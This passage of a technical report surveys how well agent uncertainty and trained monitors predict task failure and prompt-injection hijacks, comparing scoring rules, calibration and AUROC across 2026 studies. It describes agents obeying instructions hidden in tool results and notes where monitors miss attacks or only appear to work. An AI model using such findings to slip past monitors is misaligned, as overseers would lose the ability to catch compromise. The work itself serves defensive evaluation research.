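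The general rule also covers cases where correct alarms have a cost. If every alarm costs 1 because someone has to investigate it, and a miss still costs 4, the threshold rises to 1/4. The two cases are easy to confuse. An example in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn assigns a cost of 1 to a false positive and 5 to a false negative, and gives the threshold as 1/5. Elkan's formula gives 1/6, and 1/5 would be right only if true positives also cost 1.

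The Brier score can also be read as a measure of the average loss from false alarms and misses. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of c and a miss causes a loss of 1 − c, so the best threshold is c. Suppose also that c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A safe run with forecast f causes a false alarm whenever c is below f, for an average loss of f²/2. A compromised run is missed whenever c is above f, for an average loss of (1 − f)²/2. These are half the squared errors, so the Brier score is twice the average loss per run. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this result to work from 1966 and recommend the Brier score when an operator decides on each case separately and doesn't yet know the exact losses.

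An average over every possible threshold c includes values that no operator would choose, so Flores and colleagues propose restricting the average to a plausible range. For thresholds between 5% and 20%, dividing the ten forecasts by ten makes the average loss almost six times as high but only doubles the full Brier score.

### A confident agent that fails more than half the time

Stated confidence can be as badly scaled as the divided forecasts, but in the opposite direction. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) tests stated confidence on Tau2-Bench, where an agent handles customer-support requests for an airline, a retailer or a telecoms company. The agent, Gemma 4 31B, talks to a simulated user and calls tools. At every step it states the probability that it will eventually solve the task, so the forecasts concern task success,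 not compromise.

Most of these probabilities were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, but the agent solved the task in only 44.3% of the 201 runs with a clear outcome. The researchers recalibrated the confidence by Platt scaling, fitting the curve on half the runs, applying it to the other half, and swapping the halves. The three common values became about 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47.

| Forecast | AUROC | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
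|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.623 | 0.668 | 0.537 | 0.532 | −6.351 |
| Recalibrated | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.240 | −0.679 |
| Always the base rate | 0.500 | 0.557 | 0 | 0.247 | −0.687 |

AUROC and AUPRC treat failure as the positive class. The first four measures use one average forecast per run, weighted towards the early steps, while the log score covers every step. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so 0 is perfect and more negative values are worse. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper.

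Recalibration lowered AUROC by about 0.01, roughly a third of the standard error of the change, but improved the log score by 5.67 nats, about 43 standard errors. AUROC changed only because the two halves had slightly different recalibration curves, which changed the order of some runs when the researchers pooled them. In a second test, they kept the ranking fixed and rescaled the confidence in five ways. One replaced each value x with 0.4 + 0.2x, which uses no information about outcomes. AUROC and AUPRC were identical in all five cases, while the log score varied by 5.7 nats.

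The gain of 5.67 nats depends heavily on where the researchers capped the forecasts. A forecast of 1.00 for a task that fails would have an infinitely bad log score, so they capped forecasts at 0.999999, which limits the penalty to 13.8 nats. For the log score to average −6.351, roughly three quarters of the weighted forecasts in failed runs must have been at this cap. A cap of 0.999 would cut the gain by about half. The Brier score needs no cap, and it also improved, from 0.532 to 0.240.

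A companion abstract by Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, warns that a badly scaled series of forecasts can look acceptable under standard metrics, including ECE and Brier scores computed on one number per run. On Tau2-Bench, however, the ordinary ECE and Brier score both showed the problem clearly, and only the ranking measures failed to reveal it.

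Recalibrated confidence beat a constant forecast of the base rate by only 0.008 nats, and its Brier skill was about 3%. Its estimates of the risk of failure all lie between 53% and 67%, which can't be inferred from its AUROC of 0.61. An operator with an alarm threshold of 20% would therefore raise an alarm at every step of every run, just as they would with no monitor and only the base rate to go on.

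Token probabilities gave no better forecasts. For confidence based on the entropy of the tokens in each action, recalibration raised the log score from −4.083 to −0.685 but left the AUROC at 0.583.

Recalibration made less difference on StrategyQA, where the same model answered yes/no questions by searching Wikipedia, because its stated confidence was less miscalibrated there. The confidence had an AUROC of 0.701 for detecting wrong answers. Used directly as a probability, it had a log score of −0.569, worse than the −0.436 of a constant forecast. Recalibration raised the score to −0.425, slightly better than the constant forecast.

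### A score for every step

Raghu and colleagues use the log score within a measure they call the Trajectory Proper Score. An early warning consists of a series of forecasts, and this measure assesses all of them. To compute it for one run:

1. After each step t, record the forecast Fₜ that the run will eventually succeed.
2. When the run ends, set Y to 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. Score each forecast against Y with a strictly proper score S, such as the log score.
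4. Multiply each step's score by a positive weight wₜ and add up the results:

TPS = Σₜ wₜ S(Fₜ, Y)

The default weights decrease linearly from the first step to the last and add up to 1. For a run of T steps, wₜ = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1)), so four steps have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a four-step run fails after success forecasts of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the log scores are −2.30, −2.30, −0.92 and −0.22, and their weighted sum is −1.82. Scoring only the last forecast would give −0.22 and leave out the misplaced confidence of the first two steps.

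This score has its best expected value when the forecast at every step is the true probability given what has happened so far. That forecast gives the best expected value of a strictly proper score at each step, and therefore of a sum of those scores with fixed positive weights. The steps don't need to be independent, and the same argument holds if Y stands for compromise.

The proof assumes fixed weights, but the default weights depend on how long the run turns out to be. If successful runs last four steps, failed runs last nine, and half of all runs succeed, the first step has a weight of 0.4 in successful runs and 0.2 in failed ones. The first forecast that scores best is then 0.67, although the true probability of success is 0.5. Raghu and colleagues limit their theorem to runs of a fixed length for this reason. The problem would be serious for predicting compromise, because scoring should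 stop once the attacker has succeeded, so the number of scored steps depends directly on the outcome. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid this problem.

### How a summary can reward a false forecast

Many evaluations reduce the forecasts to one number per run, usually the last, the mean or the lowest, and compute a Brier score from that. Raghu and colleagues prove that untruthful forecasts can then score as well as truthful ones, or better. In their example, a run has two steps. The true probability of success is 0.5 after the first step, and either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability, after the second.

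| Summary used | Expected Brier score, truthful | Untruthful forecasts | Expected Brier score, untruthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last forecast | 0.21 | 1.0, then the true value | 0.21 |
| Mean | 0.22 | 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Lowest | 0.23 | 1.0, then the true value | 0.21 |

If only the last forecast is scored, the first can be anything because it doesn't affect the score. If the mean is scored, truthful forecasts average 0.6 or 0.4, which is too close to 0.5, so a forecaster does better by exaggerating at the second step. If the lowest forecast is scored, a truthful first forecast of 0.5 keeps the score's input at 0.5 even when the second forecast rises to 0.7. A first forecast of 1.0 avoids this because the second forecast is then the lowest.

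The Brier version of the Trajectory Proper Score ranks these forecasters correctly. Written as an average squared error, it is 0.237 for the truthful forecasts, 0.250 for the exaggerated ones and 0.403 for those that begin with 1.0.

The lowest forecast of success corresponds to the highest forecast of risk, and an alarm depends on the highest risk so far. A monitor whose first forecast of success is 1.0 reports no risk at the first step. An evaluator who selects monitors by the Brier score of each run's highest risk could therefore favor one that gives no early warning.

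The method of combining uncertainty scores across steps also affects ranking. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) measured how well uncertainty predicted task success on Tau2-Bench and another benchmark. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecoms tasks, averaging one score over the steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, while combining the steps another way gave 0.228. AUROC and AUPRC put the signals in nearly the same order in that study, with a median rank correlation of 0.94, so reporting both is no substitute for a measure of calibration.

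### Runs that stop before the outcome

Some runs reach a step limit and so have no outcome to score, and leaving them out can distort the sample. Raghu and colleagues gave the same agent 500 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store, with a limit of 30 steps. The agent finished 163 runs and reached the limit in 145. The other 192 ended because the agent wrote commands that the software couldn't read. The researchers excluded these 192 runs because bad commands are probably a sign of trouble with the task.

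Of the remaining 308 runs, 145 (47%) reached the limit. These were about three times as long as the finished runs, which suggests their tasks were harder, but the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

If q is the probability that a stopped run would have succeeded had it continued, the evaluator can score each of its forecasts as a weighted average of the two possible outcomes:

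q · S(F, 1) + (1 − q) · S(F, 0)

The score remains proper as long as the reason for stopping gives no information about the outcome beyond what the run so far gives. A step limit fixed in advance can meet this condition, but q is hard to find. For WebShop, the researchers set it to zero, treating every stopped run as a failure. The log score of recalibrated confidence then rose from −0.816 for finished runs alone to −0.657 for all 308 runs.

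This improvement mostly reflects the assumption. The two averages imply that the stopped runs scored −0.478 on average, which is what the mean forecast of 0.38 would score on a failed run. A constant forecast improved by about as much, 0.162 compared with 0.159. Including the stopped runs reversed one comparison. With weights that halved at each step, recalibrated confidence was slightly better than the constant forecast on finished runs but slightly worse on all runs.

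The researchers tested the assumption that runs stopped at the step limit are failures on HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions that need facts from several pages. They restarted stopped runs up to ten times each and got enough usable results for 87 of them. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded. Most of the runs never recovered, but 23% succeeded more than half the time. The forecasts scored −0.574 with these measured probabilities and −0.469 with every stopped run counted as a failure, so the assumption made the forecasts look better than they were.

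Someone evaluating compromise prediction makes the same kind of assumption when they label a run "safe" because the attacker hadn't succeeded by the step limit. A monitor that stops the agent creates a harder problem, because it ends the runs that look most dangerous before their outcomes are known. Raghu and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover this case. Letting the runs continue in a sandbox after the alarm would supply the missing outcomes.

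All of these experiments used one model and one way of prompting it, and every outcome was either a success or a failure. The proof that a change of scale leaves ranking unchanged holds for any model, but the size of the effect and the finding that recalibrated confidence barely beats the base rate both depend on the model used.

### When ranking and calibration fail together

*Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026), a study from outside agent security, found the opposite pattern to Tau2-Bench. It tested a detector for fake user profiles that promote products in recommender systems. The detector uses only the numerical summaries that a recommendation model makes of the profiles. The researchers tried increasingly realistic fakes on three datasets and averaged each result over eight repetitions.

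| Dataset and attack | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, simple fakes | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Films, varied artificial fakes | 0.945 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| DVDs, copied profiles | 0.846 | 0.187 | 0.151 |
| Musical instruments, copied profiles | 0.805 | 0.263 | 0.183 |
| Films, copied profiles | 0.533 | 0.326 | 0.246 |
| Films, copied profiles with a second type of fake | 0.494 | 0.374 | 0.232 |

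Calibration gets worse as ranking gets worse. The hardest fakes copy a real user's list of items and add one to three products, which makes their summaries nearly identical to those of real users. Swarup and colleagues prove that if fake and real profiles have identically distributed summaries, no detector that relies on the summaries can do better than chance.

But a detector with no information can still be well calibrated. In the last row, about 27 of 571 test profiles were fake, or 4.7%. A constant forecast of 4.7% would also have an AUROC of 0.5, but its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.045. The detector's Brier score was 0.232, about five times as high. Because fakes were about equally common at every forecast level, its ECE of 0.374 suggests an average forecast of around 42%. The detector had therefore lost its signal, and its forecasts were also too high for the base rate.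 Recalibration would fix only the second problem.

The different base rates also explain why the Brier score improves slightly in the last row even though AUROC falls. In the row above it, about 13% of the test profiles were fakes, so a constant forecast would score 0.114.

A simple comparison of the original item lists caught the copied profiles with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. Detecting compromised agents may also require a different signal if their uncertainty doesn't react to an attack.

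These results show how an evaluator can read the two kinds of measure together:

| Ranking | Calibration | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Simple fake profiles | The forecasts are usable, so try harder attacks |
| Good | Poor | Raw confidence on StrategyQA | Recalibrate on held-out runs |
| Weak | Good | Recalibrated confidence on Tau2-Bench | The forecasts are close to the base rate, so look for a better signal |
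| Weak | Poor | Copied profiles | Find a better signal, because recalibration alone won't help |

If a monitor moves to a new environment and its AUROC holds steady while its Brier skill falls, the scale of its scores or the base rate has probably changed. If its AUROC falls, the signal is separating compromised runs from safe ones less well, perhaps because the attacks are different or the safe runs look more suspicious.

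### If the operator only needs a threshold

An operator who only wants an alarm doesn't need calibrated forecasts if they choose the threshold from labelled runs and then use it under the same conditions. With the divided forecasts, a threshold of 0.02 raises the same alarms as 0.2 did before, at the same cost of 4. Elkan recommends choosing the threshold this way for naive Bayes classifiers, which often rank cases well but give probabilities that are too extreme. Calibration is also unnecessary if an analyst reads a fixed number of alerts a day, since which runs the analyst sees then depends only on their order.

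Choosing a threshold this way still requires outcome data. Flores and colleagues point out that finding the best threshold for badly scaled forecasts amounts to recalibrating them. The chosen threshold can also overfit the data. For the ten original forecasts, a threshold of 0.30 has the lowest cost, 3, but it beats 0.2 only because run H, with a forecast of 0.25, happened to stay safe.

The objection fails when the harm from a missed hijack varies between actions. Suppose a missed hijack is 4 times as bad as a false alarm when the agent can only send routine emails, but 99 times as bad when it can transfer money. The thresholds are then 0.2 and 0.01. The operator can calculate both if the forecasts are calibrated, but has to find each from data if they are badly scaled, and finding a threshold for a 1% risk takes a very large number of runs.

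A change in the base rate also changes the threshold. If each safe run is counted ten times, keeping the threshold at 0.2 would cause 40 false alarms, at a cost of 40, while never raising an alarm would cost only 16. The earlier correction for a new base rate, which Elkan also derives, assumes that compromised and safe runs otherwise look the same as before. Under this correction, a risk of 20% corresponds to an original forecast of 0.71. Using 0.71 as the threshold lowers the cost to 18, which is still higher than the cost of never raising an alarm, but the operator can calculate the new threshold without collecting new attacks.

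The scores can also shift. When the backdoor detector was applied to new tools, it flagged almost nothing despite an AUROC of 0.864. Checking calibration on the new tools would have revealed the problem, though good calibration on the old ones would not have prevented it.

A single threshold can also fail within one run if calibration differs between early and late steps. Forecasts that are too low early on delay the alarm and leave less time to act, while forecasts that are too high later cause false alarms.

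## Deep-research agents: how early uncertainty becomes informative

Ranking can also differ between early and late steps. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for deep-research agents, which answer hard questions through long sequences of web searches. The study tried to predict wrong final answers, so its results concern task failure, not compromise.

The agents could search Google and read web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. Li and colleagues tested five models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All were open-weight because closed models don't provide the token probabilities the researchers needed. The questions came from three benchmarks: 200 from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online, 289 from its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted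 each question eight times, for a total of 25,840 runs.

At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also computed perplexity, entropy, and the highest entropy and highest negative log-probability of any single token. They took eleven evenly spaced points in each run, from 0% to 100%, and calculated AUROC at each point using only the run up to that point. They left out runs of fewer than 11 steps. HLE runs averaged 13.5 steps, so the curves for that benchmark describe its longer runs.

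At the end of the run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. At the halfway point no signal had a mean above 0.60, and at 90% every signal was still below 0.70. The values for stated confidence, averaged over the three benchmarks, were:

| Model | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
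| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

Confidence measured halfway through a run would be of little use to an operator. About 62% of runs failed, so flagging every run would give a precision of about 0.62. At the halfway point, an alarm at confidence below 0.8 caught 62% of the failures with a precision of 0.68, and an alarm below 0.9 caught 96% with a precision of 0.64. If we treat these averages as one dataset, the two alarms would also interrupt about 48% and 88% of the successful runs. At the end of the run, the same thresholds would flag only about 4% and 17% of the successful runs, while catching 46% and 76% of the failures.

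Stated confidence was also far too high. At the halfway point it averaged 77%, although only 31% of runs succeeded, and the ECE was 0.463. By the end the average had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 0.342. Both ECE values almost exactly equal the gap between mean confidence and success rate, so confidence was too high in practically every bin. Recalibration could correct this overconfidence but would leave the halfway AUROC at 0.60.

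The wording of the prompt might explain part of the early weakness. The main prompt asked how likely the next action was to find relevant information, not whether the final answer would be right. Li and colleagues therefore tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, with one model on two benchmarks. AUROC was again low early on and rose sharply at the end.

### More signals, same result

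Summarising the confidence history or combining signals didn't help much. The researchers tried six summaries of the confidence history. The best one at the halfway point was the lowest confidence so far, which raised the mean AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. They also trained logistic regressions and a gradient-boosting classifier on all five signals together, but none did better than stated confidence alone at any point of the run.

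Disagreement between repeated attempts could not give early warning because the tested versions compare completed runs. Even once the runs were complete, it was mostly worse than stated confidence at ranking failures, except on HLE.

However, the runs did contain earlier signs of failure. In a small experiment, a second model, GLM-5.1, read each GLM-4.7 run on BrowseComp up to a given point and estimated the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches.

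| Share of run completed | AUROC, external monitor | AUROC, agent's stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.622 | 0.555 | +0.067 |
| 30% | 0.663 | 0.584 | +0.079 |
| 50% | 0.680 | 0.560 | +0.120 |
| 70% | 0.727 | 0.584 | +0.143 |
| 90% | 0.767 | 0.701 | +0.066 |
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.933 | −0.127 |

An evaluator who saw only the last row would choose stated confidence, which is the worse signal in every other row. A single AUROC at the end of the run therefore does not measure early warning. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) has the same limit. It reports AUROCs of up to 0.73 and 0.71 for two models from a combination of 14 uncertainty estimators. Those values come from completed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, so they show that uncertainty is related to failure but not when the relation appears.

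### Changing direction

Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. One BrowseComp question asks for a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent's confidence was 70 and then 65 while it searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, 60 when it switched to the Nobel laureate, and 55 when it combined the two clues. That last search led to the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rose to 85, 90 and 95 over the next three steps. An alarm at step 4, when confidence was lowest, would have interrupted the search that solved the problem.

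To count switches, the researchers searched the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On 200 runs that they had labelled by hand, this method made almost no false detections but missed about a quarter of the switches. It found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 36.9% of HLE runs.

They then aligned the runs at the last switch and measured the rank correlation between confidence and a correct answer. In the five steps before the switch, the correlation stayed below 0.15 in absolute value for every combination of model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5.

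Hard questions could explain this if they cause both more switching and less informative confidence. To check, the researchers grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. One step before the last switch, AUROC was 0.490 for hard questions, 0.539 for medium ones and 0.567 for easy ones. Five steps after the switch, it had risen to 0.742, 0.821 and 0.766, respectively.

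This check doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that confidence becomes more informative after the last switch because those steps are closer to the final answer. Comparing these steps with steps equally far from the end in runs without a switch would help separate the two explanations. The difference between benchmarks is also smaller than the path-switching account might suggest. GLM-4.7's halfway AUROC was 0.560 on BrowseComp, where runs averaged 8.5 switches, and had a mean of about 0.61 on the other two benchmarks, where runs averaged 4.7 and 1.3 switches.

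Coding tasks support this explanation better. Searching doesn't change the web, so an agent can freely abandon a search, whereas a command that alters files limits what the agent can do next. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, GLM-4.7 averaged 2.13 switches per run, and stated confidence halfway through a run had AUROCs of 0.655 to 0.781 across three models. But coding differs from web search in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that switching is the cause.

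### Restarting after the answer

Li and colleagues also compared two published ways of acting on low confidence. The first pauses the agent whenever its confidence falls below 0.8 and has it reflect and replan. The second lets the agent finish, then restarts the task if confidence in the final answer is below 0.9, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With two models on all three benchmarks, restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, and accuracy kept rising with more attempts allowed, up to ten.

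This is useful advice for web research, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a late signal. A restart gives the agent a fresh attempt, which might help even if the trigger were random, while replanning continues the old attempt. Mid-run interventions can also do harm by themselves. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, intervening at a random step in runs that would otherwise have succeeded lowered the average score by up to 0.14 with one model and 0.32 with the other.

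### Three ways to line up the runs

To plot AUROC over time, an evaluator has to decide which steps of different runs to compare. The horizontal axis can show the step number, the share of the run completed or the number of steps before the event.

The step number is the only one of these that an operator knows while the agent is working. At each step t, the evaluator should include only the runs still at risk, which are those that haven't ended and haven't yet been compromised:

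Rₜ = {i : run i continues after step t and has no compromise up to step t}

AUROC at step t then compares the scores of runs in Rₜ that are later compromised with the scores of those that stay safe. If runs stayed in Rₜ after being compromised, detecting attacks that had already succeeded would raise a monitor's AUROC.

The curve can change even if the monitor gains no information, because the set of runs changes. Suppose the ten invented runs keep their step-5 forecasts and the six safe ones last at least nine steps. Runs D, C and G then leave the set when they are compromised at steps 6, 7 and 8.

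| After step | Runs at risk | Compromised later | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 19/24 = 0.792 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 14/18 = 0.778 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.750 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 6/6 = 1.000 |

The last value comes from a single run whose forecast hasn't changed since step 5, although it looks like a perfect warning one step before the compromise. Such a curve should therefore show the number of compromised and safe runs used to calculate each point.

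Step 3 in one run may also be an entirely different operation from step 3 in another, as Mao (2026) points out in *Thesis Proposal*. A signal that appears whenever an agent begins to write its answer would therefore be spread across many step numbers, and the curve would understate it.

Li and colleagues use the share of the run completed, which brings those stages closer together. But nobody knows during a run whether it is 50% complete, and run length often depends on the outcome. If every failed run lasts 40 steps and every successful one lasts 20, the failed runs are at step 20 at the halfway point and the successful ones are at step 10, so a signal that only counts steps has an AUROC of 1. When runs are compared at the same step number, the count is the same for all of them and its AUROC is 0.5. Any signal that tends to rise or fall as a run gets longer can gain or lose in the same way.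 The lowest confidence so far never rises during a run, so even its small improvement from 0.60 to 0.62 may partly reflect run length.

Counting steps back from a compromise shows most clearly whether a signal changes just before it. Safe runs have no compromise to count back from, so the evaluator has to choose a step in each of them for comparison. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which trains a monitor to predict failures in multi-agent systems, uses a method that would also work for evaluation. It gives each successful run a starting step drawn at random from the steps at which failed runs went wrong. It then balances the partial runs from both groups by where they end and how far they are from that starting step. Without such matching, a monitor could appear to predict failure when it only separates early steps from late ones.

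Counting back from a compromise also hides how often the same pattern occurs without one. If uncertainty rises two steps before every hijack but also twenty times in an ordinary run, the curve for compromised runs looks excellent, even though an alarm based on it would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

An evaluator who tests a stopping rule doesn't have to choose an axis. *Divergent Paths* (2026) stops a run only once the predicted probability of success or failure passes a threshold, and lets the other runs finish. It then plots accuracy on the stopped runs against the share of steps saved. The rule uses only information an operator would have at the time, but the harm from stopping a run that would have succeeded still has to be measured separately.

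### Other claims of early warning

*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) claims much earlier detection than Li and colleagues found possible. It predicts task failure for three models on the customer-support conversations of Tau2-Bench. The score at each step is the largest of four weighted quantities: the mean negative log-probability of the less predictable content words, repetition of earlier messages, mismatch between a tool call and its result, and mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. Only the first is an uncertainty signal in the sense used here. Over complete runs, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.673 to 0.809, compared with 0.468 to 0.649 for normalised entropy.

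A failure counted as detected early if the score crossed a threshold in the first 20% of the run. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this happened in 68.0% of failed airline tasks, 97.3% of failed retail tasks and 97.4% of failed telecoms tasks. Semantic entropy, the strongest existing signal, reached 56.0%, 66.2% and 82.1% respectively.

These figures cover only failed runs. Tayebati and colleagues say they chose the threshold "based on AUROC", and they report no false-alarm rate with the early results. We can estimate a minimum false-alarm rate for the retail tasks. If a share f of successful runs also crossed the threshold early, recall is at least 0.973 at every false-alarm rate above f, so the area under the ROC curve is at least 0.973 × (1 − f). If the early score ranked runs no better than the complete-run score, which had an AUROC of 0.673, f must be at least 31%. The true rate could be much higher.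 For two of the models, the typical median alarm came after 3.3% to 12.5% of the run, and 3.3% is the first step of a 30-step conversation. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of almost every run would produce the same early-warning curve.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report false alarms in *PrefixGuard*. They trained a small recurrent network on the text of each step, including the action, the tool and its result, without any measure of the model's uncertainty. The data were about 62,000 runs from Tau2-Bench, TerminalBench, WebArena (web tasks) and SkillsBench (tasks that test agents' use of packaged skills). For a horizon of H steps, the network predicts whether the run will end in failure within the next H steps, and for an infinite horizon, whether it will fail at all.

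The researchers set each threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger an alarm before their last step. They measured lead time as a share of run length and counted missed failures as zero lead time.

| Benchmark | Horizon | False-alarm rate | Failures flagged before the last step | Mean lead, share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena | Infinite | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
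| Tau2-Bench | 3 steps | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| Tau2-Bench | Infinite | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench | Infinite | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
| TerminalBench | Infinite | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

With an infinite horizon, the mean lead was about half the run, at a false-alarm rate near 10%. This is the best evidence of the three that failure can be predicted early. A simpler detector in the same study shows why recall should be reported with lead time. It looked for unusual action counts and flagged every failure on Tau2-Bench with 8.7% false alarms, but its mean lead was only 8.2% of the run, or little more than one step in a run of average length.

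The main weakness is that every task in the test set also appeared in the training set. TerminalBench has only 89 tasks and the researchers had over 34,000 runs of them, so the network could have learned which tasks usually fail and recognised them from the first few steps. That would help forecast failure on familiar tasks, but it wouldn't show that the monitor had detected anything going wrong during a run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks and agents.

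Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, use a narrower target, the decisive error, which is the earliest step at which a correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. They collected about 2,300 runs of multi-agent systems on mathematics, coding and general tasks. They inserted the error themselves in some failed runs, and in others they had several language models vote on where it occurred. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read each run step by step and raise an alarm at the error.

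Their trained model raised an alarm on 2.4% of safe runs and identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general model they tried, identified the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised an alarm on 43.2% of safe ones. A method based on perplexity scored 14.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall for the exact step, compared with 66.4 for the trained model.

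In this study, "early" means before the run ends. The model has to detect an error that has already happened, so even a perfect alarm would not come before the error. An alarm at step 10 may also name step 6 as the mistake, so the average distance of 0.59 steps between the named step and the true one doesn't measure how soon the alarm followed the error. The labels are also open to doubt. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) notes that several datasets of first mistakes rely on someone's judgement of where the run went wrong, and language models' votes are judgements too.

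None of these studies contradicts the finding that ordinary uncertainty signals are weak early on. The two with the clearest results use methods that learn from the text of the run, and the third combines token probabilities with signs of repetition and mismatch.

### A hijack has a starting step

A deep-research agent has many chances to switch paths and recover before it answers, which makes its early confidence uninformative. A hijacked agent may have no chance to recover. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated bank, most hijacked agents called the attacker's tool immediately.

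In the ten invented runs, C and D read the hostile text only at step 4, so nothing in their behaviour at step 3 could reveal the attack. An AUROC near 0.5 at step 3 might therefore reflect late injections rather than a poor signal. Plotting AUROC against the share of the run completed would make these two explanations even harder to tell apart, because the halfway point comes before the injection in some runs and after it in others.

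It is better to count steps from the injection than from the moment of compromise, because every attacked run has an injection, even when the agent resists. Comparing compromised and resisted runs at the same number of steps after injection shows whether the signal predicts a successful attack or only responds to hostile text. Clean runs have no injection, so they need a matched step, such as one where the agent reads a harmless email of similar length.

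The at-risk set matters even more on this axis. If nine in ten hijacks succeed on the first action after injection, only a tenth of the compromised runs are still at risk one step later. The curve then has only one point with enough data to trust, measured after the agent reads the hostile text and before it acts. Slower attacks, such as the backdoor spread over several agents or the gradual drift studied by He and colleagues, would leave more points to measure.

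Waiting for the final step also works poorly for compromise, because restarting the agent may not undo the harm. Rerunning a web search can correct a wrong answer, but the email assistant can't recall the resignation letter after sending it. The agent's final confidence may not be low either, since a compromised agent can complete the user's task correctly and also send the attacker a copy.

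## Agents under attack: uncertainty compared with other signals

To test directly whether uncertainty predicts a hijack, a study needs a measure of the agent's uncertainty, a label for runs in which the attacker succeeded, and a metric such as AUROC for how well the measure predicts the label. Seven studies from 2026 come close, but none has all three. Some measure entropy but predict an event other than compromise, while others predict something close to compromise from a signal other than uncertainty.

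### Entropy when an agent obeys

Zhu and colleagues' study of a simulated bank comes closest to this report's topic. They count a run as hijacked when the agent calls the attacker's tool, which is compromise in the strict sense. The attacks were instructions hidden in text that the agent's tools returned, such as a note on a transaction. They succeeded in 82% to 100% of the 576 scenarios, depending on the model.

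Hijacked runs had higher token entropy only in later turns. At first they looked much like runs that kept to the user's task. Zhu and colleagues report the averages and spread of entropy but none of the five measures for it, so we can't tell how often a hijacked run would have higher entropy than a safe one.

The choice of safe runs is a bigger problem. Every attack on LLaMA3-8B, GLM4-9B and Gemma3-12B succeeded, so these models have no runs in which the agent read the hostile text but did not follow it. Their safe runs must have come from tasks without an attack. A difference in entropy between such groups could simply mean that entropy rises when the agent reads hostile text, whether or not it follows it.

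Qwen3-14B was hijacked in about 472 scenarios and avoided the attacker's tool in the other 104. Higher entropy in the hijacked scenarios would be evidence that entropy tracks whether the agent obeys an attack, not just whether it is exposed to one, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

### Uncertainty and wrong tool calls

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, report AUROC for an agent's own uncertainty under attack. They ran three open models on 96 tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that also supplied the simulated bank. They tested each model without an attack and under three kinds of attack: prompt injection, system override and tool poisoning.

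At each step they computed the mean entropy and mean negative log-probability of the tokens in the tool call, and the disagreement among four sampled calls. They compared these with a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it writes the call. They trained the probe only on runs without an attack. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Condition | Steps | Entropy | Negative log-probability | Disagreement | Probe |
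|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | No attack | 303 | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.650 | 0.699 |
| | Prompt injection | 307 | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.650 | 0.676 |
| | System override | 270 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
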